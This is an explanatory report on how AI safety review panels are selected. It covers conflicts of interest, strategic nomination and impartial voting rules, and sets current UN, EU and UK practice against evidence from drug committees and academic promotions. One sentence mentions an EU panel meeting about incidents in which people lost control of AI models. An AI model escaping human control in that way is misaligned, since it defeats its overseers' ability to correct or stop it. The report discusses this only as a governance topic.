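# Conflicts of interest and strategic nomination in selecting AI safety review panels

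## What goes wrong when interested people choose a review panel?

A review panel is a group of experts that a government, regulator or company appoints to assess AI systems, their risks, or their developers' safety claims. Most panels advise but don't make the final decision. The European Commission, for instance, has recruited 60 experts to alert its AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for those models. The United Nations has a panel of 40 experts that summarizes the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year.

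Even when a panel only advises, its advice can have serious consequences for a developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to support a formal alert about a general-purpose model, so on a panel of 60 the 31st vote can decide whether a company comes under scrutiny. This gives interested parties a reason to care who the members are. The people best able to judge who is qualified tend to work in the same field as the candidates, and are often candidates themselves or the colleagues, employers or rivals of candidates.

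People choose people at several points in a panel's life. First, somebody nominates candidates, and an appointing authority, the body with the final say, picks among them. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes an open call, considers the names that member states put forward and recommends a list of 40, which the Assembly appoints. Once the panel sits, its members usually have a say in who leads it. The European panel recommends its own chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints the chair. The division of labour also matters, because whoever drafts an opinion also frames it. On the European panel, the Commission consults the chair and may name a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. When seats on that panel fall vacant, the Commission fills them itself, from a reserve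 list where it can. In some other institutions, the sitting members choose new members or their own successors, a practice called co-optation.

At any of these steps, the people choosing may have a stake in the result. Some want to sit on the panel or chair it, for the prestige, pay or access. A professor who hopes for such an appointment may not care what the panel recommends. Others want the panel to find a certain model safe or unsafe, and care who sits on it only for that reason. A company's policy officer, for example, may care a great deal about the finding while having no chance of a seat. Many people have both interests, but a safeguard against one can be useless against the other.

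Most of the mathematical work on peer selection deals with people's interest in winning a seat themselves. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) assumes that a person's selfish preferences bear only on whether that person wins, and that everyone also has a disinterested opinion about who else deserves to. According to *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025), the entire literature on peer selection assumes that nobody cares who wins if they do not. This assumption is convenient but often false. The survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists nepotism among the things that experiments keep finding and most models leave out.

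### Five experts choose a chair

Suppose five panel members, A, B, C, D and E, choose a chair from among themselves. Each nominates one other person, the person with the most nominations wins, and a tie goes to whoever comes first alphabetically. A, C and E think B is the best qualified, while B and D think A is. If everyone nominates honestly, B wins by three to two.

A can win the chair by naming C instead of B. B then drops to two nominations, A still has two, C has one, and the tie between A and B is broken alphabetically in A's favor. A gains no supporters this way and wins only by withholding a vote that A believed B, the closest rival, deserved. Nobody can tell this from the ballots, because A might really admire C.

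Now suppose that A is honest and C is the interested party. Nobody has nominated C for chair, and C does not want the job. C thinks B is the most capable of the five but expects A to steer the panel towards a finding that C favours. C therefore votes for A, who wins three to two.

| Nominator | Honest ballots | A hides an opinion | C steers the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | **C** | B |
| B | A | A | A |
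| C | B | B | **A** |
| D | A | A | A |
| E | B | B | B |
| Count | B 3, A 2 | A 2, B 2, C 1 | A 3, B 2 |
| Chair | B | A, on the tie-break | A |

A sincere nomination names the person the nominator believes is best qualified. A strategic nomination names someone else to get an outcome the nominator prefers, and both switches in the table are strategic. (Some voting theorists use "strategic nomination" for a different manoeuvre, in which a candidate with no chance of winning enters or leaves a race to change who wins.) Olckers and Walsh point out that people who rank or grade their peers, instead of nominating them, have the same reason to mark down their closest competitor.

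*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) gives the classic, slightly narrower definition of strategic voting, in which a voter secures a preferred outcome by misrepresenting his preferences. C's vote is not strategic by that definition, because C prefers A as chair and votes for A. The ballot is false only if it is read as C's answer to who is best qualified.

An appointing authority asks experts for nominations because they know things about one another's competence that it does not, and a strategic ballot distorts that information. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a neutral technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. van Hees (2006) went further and argued that democrats need not worry about manipulation, in part because a manipulative vote is not always insincere. That may well be right for elections, in which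 a ballot expresses what the voter wants, but the argument applies poorly to expert panels.

### Impartial and strategyproof rules

Holzman and Moulin give a short argument that counting nominations goes wrong under every tie-break, not just the alphabetical one. Suppose A names B, B names C, C names D, D names E and E names A. Everybody has one nomination, so the tie-break has to pick the winner. If it picks A, then A's own ballot decided whether A won, because C would have won with two nominations if A had named C. An A who honestly favoured C would therefore do better to name B. The same argument works for whichever of the five the tie-break picks.

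A rule is impartial if a person's nominations never change that person's own chance of selection. To test this, one holds everyone else's ballots fixed, changes one person's ballot in every possible way, and checks that this person's chance stays the same. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Whether a voter gains depends on what that voter wants, so testing whether a rule is strategyproof requires knowing the voters' preferences, whereas impartiality can be tested from the rule alone.

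For people who care only about winning a seat, strategyproofness and impartiality are the same property. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) assumes such people and defines a selection rule as "strategyproof" if changing a person's ballot never changes that person's own chance of selection. Ruling out gains requires ruling out losses too, because if switching from ballot X to ballot Y lowered someone's chance, a person whose honest ballot was Y would gain by submitting X. Alon and colleagues call their assumption about motives "extreme", but it is also why Gibbard's theorem does not apply. That theorem says that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent strategic voting when voters may have any preferences at all.

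When voters have a stake in the conclusion, a rule can have one of the two properties without the other, and the five honest ballots are enough to show this. Holzman and Moulin describe a rule they call majority with default. One member, say E, is the default chair, and E's ballot does not count. Any of the other four becomes chair by getting at least three of the four ballots that count. If nobody does, E becomes chair. This rule is impartial: A, for example, wins only if B, C and D all name A, and A's own ballot cannot affect that. On the honest ballots, A and B get two nominations each, so nobody reaches three and E becomes chair.

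D named A but is unhappy with the result, because D thinks E would block the issue that D most wants the panel to take up, whereas B would at least let it through. So D names B instead, and B wins with the ballots of A, C and D. D had no chance of becoming chair either way, but still gained by casting a false ballot. Majority with default is strategyproof if all five care only about becoming chair themselves, but not if one of them, like D, also cares which of the others does. Bloch and colleagues find that when people have friends and enemies among the candidates, a truthful rule must be impartial and must also keep people from shifting the odds towards their friends or away from their enemies.

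An impartial rule, under which people's ballots cannot affect their own results, has limits even when everyone cares only about winning a seat. Every possible ballot serves the voter equally well, so the rule removes any selfish reason to lie without adding one to tell the truth. Theorists assume that people will then report their disinterested opinions. That seems a fair description of many experts, but a slight preference about the panel's conclusions is enough to break the assumption. An impartial rule protects equally well against members who don't want to be chair and would otherwise use their votes to give the job to someone else.

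The literature measures these rules with three symbols. The number of people who nominate and can be chosen is *n*, and the number of seats is *k*, so the chair election has *n* = 5 and *k* = 1. The approximation ratio, α, is the share of the highest possible nomination total that a rule guarantees to its chosen members. For every possible set of ballots,

nominations of the chosen members ≥ α × (the most nominations that any *k* people have between them),

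with an average on the left if the rule uses chance. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, write α this way, as a number between 0 and 1. Alon and colleagues turn the fraction upside down, so that a ratio of 4 in their paper is a guaranteed share of one quarter. Simply counting nominations has α = 1, because the most-nominated person always wins. Majority with default has α = 0: on the honest ballots above E becomes chair with no nominations at all, while B has three. Note that α takes the ballots at face value. A perfect score for plain counting is worth little if the rule has tempted people to lie.

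### Conflicts of interest and the usual remedies

Institutions that convene experts have mostly focused on the conflicts of interest of individual experts. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias, or reasonably appear to bias, an expert's judgment. The UN General Assembly requires candidates for its AI panel to disclose these three kinds of interest when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their service. WHO, the UN's health agency, has detailed guidelines that also cover the interests of an expert's spouse, employer and close colleagues where the work could affect them. The US National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) sets a narrower test for disqualification. An expert fails it by having a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably",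 or a current tie, such as a job or a consultancy, to an organisation with such an interest. Assets worth less than $15,000 do not count.

Conflict-of-interest rules treat opinions more leniently than financial interests. WHO expects its experts to hold views and says intellectual bias may or may not amount to a conflict. It is concerned about the leader of an organisation that has publicly and repeatedly taken a fixed position on the matter under review. The National Academies will appoint a person with strong views who remains open to changing them, and may add members with opposing views for balance. Such rules therefore catch a stake in the conclusion fairly well when the stake is financial, but much less well when it is a conviction. They hardly catch a stake in the seat itself. For example, WHO asks experts about interests that relate to the subject of the work, and A's ambition to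 be chair is not one.

The three usual remedies are disclosure, recusal and exclusion. With disclosure, the expert takes part and the others know about the interest. WHO considers this suitable mainly for minor interests, and concedes that the conflict remains, although colleagues and readers can discount what the expert says. A recused member sits out one decision but stays on the panel, while exclusion keeps the person off the panel. WHO officials choose among the three by weighing the size of the interest against the safeguards available, and by considering what a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would think. The National Academies exclude conflicted experts unless they can find nobody else who has the expertise, is free to serve and has no conflict. In a field as small as AI safety, that may happen fairly often.

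All three remedies apply to people and leave the method of counting votes unchanged, but that method caused the problem in the chair election. If A openly declares an ambition to be chair, A's vote for C still counts and A still wins. If A recuses by abstaining from the vote but remains a candidate, the ballots of B, C, D and E split two and two, and the alphabetical tie-break makes A chair, the same result as A's dishonest vote produced. Excluding A as both voter and candidate does make B chair, since C and E still name B and nobody else can get more than two nominations. But it bars a candidate whom two of the five members think the best, and a panel can hardly bar every member who would like to lead it.

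The European regulation covers members' independence and the panel's voting rules in separate articles. The European Commission bars members from having any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. It leaves the voting rules to the panel, which adopts them by simple majority on a proposal from its secretariat.

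## How are AI safety review panels chosen today?

The UN and the European Commission both filled their AI panels in the first half of 2026, starting with open calls for experts to apply. By contrast, governments name the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that the UK government commissioned. Anthropic has a trust whose members choose their own successors. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a panel to verify whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They did not say how they would choose the panel's members.

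### The UN panel

Experts could apply to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI between 25 September and 31 October 2025 by filling in a form and emailing a CV. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered an unpaid three-year term and covered fields from machine learning and AI security to ethics and international law. Governments could also nominate candidates. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat.

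Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres described their review as independent. They were probably more independent than any company or government would have been, but they had a stake of their own because they also provide staff for the panel's secretariat. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking funds. Oweke adds that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the digital office, but that office coordinates it. The UN says the secretariat only supports the panel and does not direct its scientific work or approve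 its findings.

On 4 February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed 40 people for the 40 seats on the Scientific Panel on AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly formally appoints the members, but it had little choice because the list had no spare names. On 12 February it appointed all 40 in a single vote, by 117 to 2. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

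The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. That second complaint deserves some sympathy, even from the panel's supporters. The published criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions, genders and levels of development. With 2,600 applicants, many different lists of 40 could have met them.

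Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Russia's nominee. Its delegate said this person had close links with Russian institutions and was "managing a leading State-owned bank", which raised a potential conflict of interest. The only Russian on the UN's *Panel Members* page is Andrei Neznamov, listed in a narrower role as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at the bank Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on all 40 members at once, so Ukraine registered its objection by abstaining on the whole list, and Neznamov joined the panel with the others.

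The resolution that created the panel allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and 34 other countries have one. ETH Zürich and Princeton each have two professors on the panel, and no company has more than one employee on it. The cap stops a single country or employer from dominating the panel, but it does not keep out people with conflicts of interest. The only employees the resolution excludes altogether are those of the UN system.

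As a result, people who work for AI developers can sit on the panel. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The UN's list includes a research leader at Google DeepMind, the head of a Microsoft lab in Kenya, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. The count would be higher if it included other commercial ties. Neznamov works at Sberbank, for example, and another member, Román Orús, is a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. These people may well know things about advanced AI that academics do not. But their employers have a financial interest in what the panel concludes, and an employee who helps write an unwelcome finding may have to explain it at work.

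During the negotiations, governments argued more about their own influence than about companies' influence. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a greater role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence on the panel. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but the governments wrote no rule against appointing those companies' staff. They relied only on the cap and a duty to disclose.

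The panel's members first voted on one another at their inaugural meeting on 3 March 2026, nineteen days after their appointment. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The UN General Assembly had required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allowed up to three vice-chairs. The requirement splits the candidates into two groups, so a member from a developed country cannot lose a co-chair's post to someone from a developing one. Members can still withhold votes from their closest rivals, as A did in the chair election described earlier, because those rivals are in the same group.

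The resolution does not set a voting method for these posts, and it leaves the panel's other procedures open. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how to approve reports. According to Oweke, governments adopted a vague resolution as a political compromise because they could not agree on detailed principles. The co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore work out the rules of procedure, which makes their election more important than their titles suggest. After the February vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

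### What the UN discloses

UN panel members have to disclose their interests, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for releasing its first report in July without declarations of individual members' interests, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The UN's website shows that a member works for Meta, but without the declarations outsiders cannot tell whether another member owns shares in Meta or consults for it.

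Other scientific bodies differ in how much they reveal about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues describe a range from the European Medicines Agency, which puts experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, through WHO, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, to the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews individual disclosures in confidence. They want the UN panel to follow the most open of these models. They also want it to have a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, because they think disclosure alone is not enough. They disclose at the end of the article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

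The UN's defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and under this duty to disclose. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the UN does check for conflicts, and the complaint is that outsiders have to take the results on trust.

Tucker and colleagues raise another concern, which financial declarations would not settle. They think the report gives much more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt these members' integrity. The members may have chosen their research because they consider those risks the most serious, in which case the emphasis reflects their honest expert judgment.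 But a panel with different members might have reached a different honest judgment, so people with no financial interest in AI may still want to influence who gets a seat.

The panel's funding is also disputed. Its report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders, but according to Tucker and colleagues it does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline's claim that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" goes further than the UN's FAQ. Although ties to donors do not show that a donor influenced the choice of members or their findings, they reveal a limit of the disclosure rule, because a member with nothing to declare may still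 hesitate to upset the panel's donors. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that no single donor's money supports a particular piece of work.

### The EU panel

The European Commission took applications for its scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 1 June 2026, it announced the 60 experts it had chosen in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Commission set the criteria, then chose and appointed the experts without a vote by any assembly. It had to consult the member states' representatives on the European AI Board only about how many to appoint. Applicants could include a statement from a public authority about their expertise to support their case, but they did not need a government to nominate them.

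The Commission had to appoint between one and three experts from each country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as long as suitable people applied. At least four fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members, had to come from those countries. The published list includes 49 who do.

The Commission appoints the panel and also receives its advice, through the AI Office. This arrangement protects the panel from companies better than from the Commission, which could get a quiet panel by appointing cautious people, without breaking any rule on conflicts of interest. There is no evidence that it did so, and the panel has not avoided difficult subjects. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about self-improving models and incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

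The EU's ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers is much stricter than anything in the UN's rules. It lasts for a member's whole term and covers ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Google DeepMind and Meta researchers on the UN panel probably could not serve on the EU's. According to the European Commission, most of the EU panel's experts work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Companies sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups.

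The quoted clause can be read strictly, as forbidding every job or contract with a provider because any of them could affect a person's independence, or leniently, as forbidding only those that seem likely to do so in the particular case. The regulation's preamble supports the strict reading, since it calls for experts to be independent of any provider and adds no condition. But a ban on every contract would be absurd, because it would exclude anyone who subscribes to a provider's chatbot. The rule therefore needs some qualification, which means an official has to decide which contracts matter.

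The wording of the bar does not cover several interests. It applies during the term of office, so a person who left an AI company the week before could join. It does not mention shares. It covers the expert's own contracts but not those of the expert's employer. This matters in AI safety because developers hire outside organisations to test their models, and a researcher at such an organisation may depend on a developer's money without having a contract with that developer. The regulation also requires independence and impartiality in general terms, so the Commission could still reject someone with any of these interests, but it does not have to.

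While the regulation was still a draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, asked for a wider standard in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), arguing that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. The final regulation applies a similar test to what experts must declare, but not to what disqualifies them. The European Commission (2025) told candidates in its call for applications to declare any interest that people might reasonably perceive as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members. An expert would therefore have to declare shares in an AI company, or a spouse's job there, even though the disqualification rule mentions neither.

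The Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of interests of the people it selects. Journalists and rival companies can check the declarations against what they know, which they cannot do with the UN's. Publication may or may not improve the experts' judgment.

The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. The Commission also considers possible conflicts when it assigns members to tasks. If it hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, for example, it has to consider whether that work could compromise the member's existing work for the panel. If so, it gives the panel's task to somebody else. This has the same effect as recusal, except that the Commission decides instead of the member.

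### Electing the EU panel's chair

The members of the EU panel have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Article 5 of the regulation requires a simple majority for this, which is 31 votes. The regulation does not explicitly require the Commission to appoint the members' nominees.

The regulation also doesn't say whether candidates may vote for themselves, or what happens if nobody gets 31 votes. It leaves these details to the panel, and they determine whether the election is impartial. If self-voting is allowed, a candidate with the support of 30 colleagues can supply the 31st vote and win. A ban on self-voting would prevent this, but a candidate could still deny a rival the 31st vote, force a second round and hope to win that. The ban therefore makes the election impartial only if there is a single round, and a single round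 among several candidates may well produce no winner.

Members also have a financial reason to care who becomes chair. The European Commission pays them only for work as a rapporteur or contributor, and only on tasks that the AI Office has requested. Since the Commission consults the chair when it chooses people for these tasks, a member who hopes for paid work might prefer a friendly chair to a more capable one. The payments may be too small to matter much. Still, a declaration of outside interests would not reveal this motive, because it comes from the panel's own rules.

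The same payment rule affects what the panel works on. Members are paid to answer the AI Office's questions. They may also prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for doing so.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a chair, a group of writers and an expert advisory panel. The UK government appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. The chair has the final say over who writes the report. The secretariat, which sits in the UK's AI Security Institute, advises on the choice and handles recruitment. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat also leads the work of forming the advisory panel, together with the countries whose governments nominate its members. The panel comments on drafts, and the secretariat collates the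 comments and coordinates the changes.

When each government fills its own seat, the kind of strategic nomination seen in the chair election cannot occur. Nominees do not compete with each other, so a government gains nothing by naming someone other than its favourite. But its favourite may not be the best expert. A government with a large AI industry might prefer an official who will defend that industry. It could name that person openly, and the other governments have no vote to stop it.

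The writers are handled separately because they need an employer. In April 2025 the UK government announced that it would give this work to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the AI Security Institute needed an outside organisation to find, hire and pay the specialists, and notes that Bengio and Mila had already delivered the earlier editions. The notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, values the contract at £720,000. It records a direct award without competition, on the grounds that there was only one possible supplier. It also records that officials had prepared a conflicts assessment.

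The reasoning is practical, since writers who answer to the chair may work best at the chair's own institute. It also means the government chose one person and, for that reason, gave a contract to the institute that person had founded. According to Kahl, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the conflicts assessment or at least a summary. A minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment has taken place, and that the government had given this. The minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary.

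### One expert with several roles

Bengio also sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel, and Kahl asks who checks how all these roles affect one another. He adds that Bengio chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. But Bengio is the only person on both the 40-member UN panel and the 60-member EU panel, and as one of the world's leading computer scientists he is an obvious choice for either. Kahl describes his points as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

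His most specific example is the Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. When it started in July 2025, the UK government named Bengio as a member of the fund's expert advisory board. By February 2026 the fund had chosen 60 projects, including one from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and where he is co-president. The AI Security Institute says it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

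In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the advisory board plays in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, who had stepped aside in the first round, and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl, the government answered that the board has no role in choosing individual grants. It said LawZero's grant was up to £697,756 over 21 months, paid to the organisation and not to Bengio. It did not answer the questions about declared interests and recusal.

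The first part of that answer addresses the most serious worry, because a board that does not choose the winners cannot award money to its own members. Advisers could still shape a programme's priorities in ways that favour their own kind of research. Kahl points out that the government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. The advisers could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand, and it is not publicly known whether they did.

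Members of the EU panel may not work for providers of AI systems, but this does not automatically rule out a post at a research lab such as LawZero, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. The AI Act treats a developer as a provider only once it puts a system on the market or into service, and it exempts systems that exist purely for scientific research. The bar could apply if the lab released a product.

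Each institution can apply its own rules correctly and still miss something that appears only when an expert's roles are considered together. Kahl proposes that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the work it is assigning. He does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments. His proposal seems reasonable and easy to carry out, since the institutions already ask experts to declare their professional interests.

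Kahl's more speculative point is that past appointments may help people get nominated again. When the British government appointed Bengio to chair the report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board as a credential. If institutions treat earlier appointments as evidence of quality, a fifth appointment may reflect the first four more than any new assessment. The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency of recognition to attract more recognition the Matthew effect. Outsiders cannot tell whether five appointments reflect five independent judgments or one judgment that other institutions copied.

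### Two bodies set up by companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and so has a say in who oversees the company's safety decisions, though it does not review AI models itself. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had picked the first trustees after a long search. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, a practice known as co-optation. They are not allowed to hold stock in the company directly.

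The ban on owning stock addresses a trustee's financial interest in Anthropic's profits, but not the interest in remaining a trustee. Because the group is small and terms are short, trustees who decide whether to reappoint a colleague will soon need support themselves, which may encourage them to keep one another in place. Letting trustees choose new trustees also tends to preserve the outlook of the first members. But it prevents shareholders from choosing the people who are supposed to restrain them, which was the purpose of setting up a trust.

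In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, and could have cut short some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The companies therefore had opposing interests in the panel's decision and an obvious reason to care who sat on it. Businesses in a dispute often deal with this by naming one arbitrator each and letting those two choose a third. Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose how they would choose the panel, and a new contract between them superseded the arrangement in April 2026.

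### Where members vote on one another

| Body | Who proposes members | Who appoints them | Rules on interests | Votes among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Applicants and governments; the Secretary-General recommends 40 | General Assembly | No UN staff; at most two members per nationality or affiliation; members disclose interests, but their declarations did not accompany the first report | Election of co-chairs and vice-chairs |
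| EU panel | Applicants | European Commission | No jobs or contracts with AI providers that could affect independence; public declarations | Recommendation of a chair and vice-chair |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Governments | Secretariat, working with governments | The UK government assessed conflicts in the Mila contract but has released no details | None |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees | Trustees | No direct holding of Anthropic stock | Election of new trustees |
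| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In the two panels that hold elections, members vote on one another only after someone else has appointed them. Anthropic's trust differs because its vote determines who gets a seat. The theory of impartial selection therefore applies most directly to the trust and to the election of chairs, and less directly to how the UN and the EU filled their 100 seats.

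The open calls do not ask applicants about one another, so peers cannot vote strategically. An application shows that a person wants the job and lets them make their case, but it does not include what other applicants know about their work. Many of the UN's more than 2,600 applicants must have read, reviewed or worked with others on the list, but the UN relied on three of its own offices to judge them.

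## Does a stake in the outcome change how experts judge?

AI safety panels are too new to show whether members with a stake judge differently from members without one. The best evidence comes from other fields, mainly drug regulation, university promotions and research funding. In those fields, having a stake seems to shift experts' judgments, usually modestly, but people close to a subject also tend to know more about it.

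### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The members vote on a specific product from a specific company, the sponsor, and the transcripts record their votes and declared interests. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without ties to drug companies vote.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Voting experts disclosed a financial conflict in 28% of their appearances, most often consulting work or investments. Committee members recused themselves only 22 times in those four years.

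The team then recounted the votes without the conflicted experts at 76 meetings that had each voted on a particular drug. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin. The recount never turned a favourable result into an unfavourable one, or the reverse.

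A 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, held just after the study period, went differently. Experts who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. So ties may decide an important vote even if they make no difference to the result at dozens of other meetings.

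At meetings where members disagreed, those with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. (Lurie and colleagues also describe this as a 10% higher likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, but a comparison of individual votes cannot show that.) The effect was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug despite having a financial reason to oppose it. The study found no effect for ties to the sponsor itself, but based this on only 11 meetings.

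One explanation the team offers is that a tie to any drug company is a sign that a person is sympathetic to the industry. If so, the money does not cause all of the difference in votes, and a member who gave up the consulting work would keep voting much the same way.

In 2009 the contractor ERG repeated the analysis for the FDA with meetings from 2001 to 2008, and found no significant relationship between members' ties to the sponsor and their votes for its product. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. It also separated members who had ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

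*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, published in The Milbank Quarterly, reports that committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. At those odds, a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way would side with the sponsor about 60% of the time. For members who sat only on the sponsor's advisory board, the odds were almost five times as high, which would raise an even chance to 83%. Members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it also tended to vote more favourably, if they had no ties to its competitors. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias, with an odds ratio of 1.16.

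The data only weakly support the idea that several clients are safer than one because an expert with many clients can risk annoying any of them. Judging by the reported p-values, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. The ties were also not assigned at random, and companies presumably prefer advisers who already like their products.

Both studies also cover only people the FDA allowed to vote. During the period Lurie and colleagues studied, the agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Larger stakes could well have a bigger effect.

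Declaration forms can miss financial ties that run through an expert's organization. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) looked at the non-scientists on these committees, who often hold posts in patient groups. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of them was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not examine how these people voted. Many AI safety non-profits depend on a few donors, and a form that asks only about personal income would miss their staff's ties to those donors.

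### Judging people one knows

Unlike drug committees, nominators judge people rather than products, and they often know those people. The effect of these connections is hard to study because well-connected candidates may simply be better. A Spanish system for promoting academics happened to avoid this problem.

From 2002 to 2006, academics who wanted to become associate or full professors at Spanish public universities had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven, drawn by lot from the eligible professors. Two candidates might each have a former thesis adviser in the draw, but only one adviser might be selected. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, compared such candidates across 967 exams and more than 31,000 applications. Because chance decided who had an acquaintance on the committee, the difference in their results measures the effect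 of the connection.

| Candidate's tie to a committee member | Effect on the chance of promotion (average: about 11%) | Later research by those promoted, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 percentage points higher | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points higher | Weaker |
| Weak tie, such as having served on the same thesis committee | 2 points higher | Stronger |
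| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | No detectable effect | Not reported |

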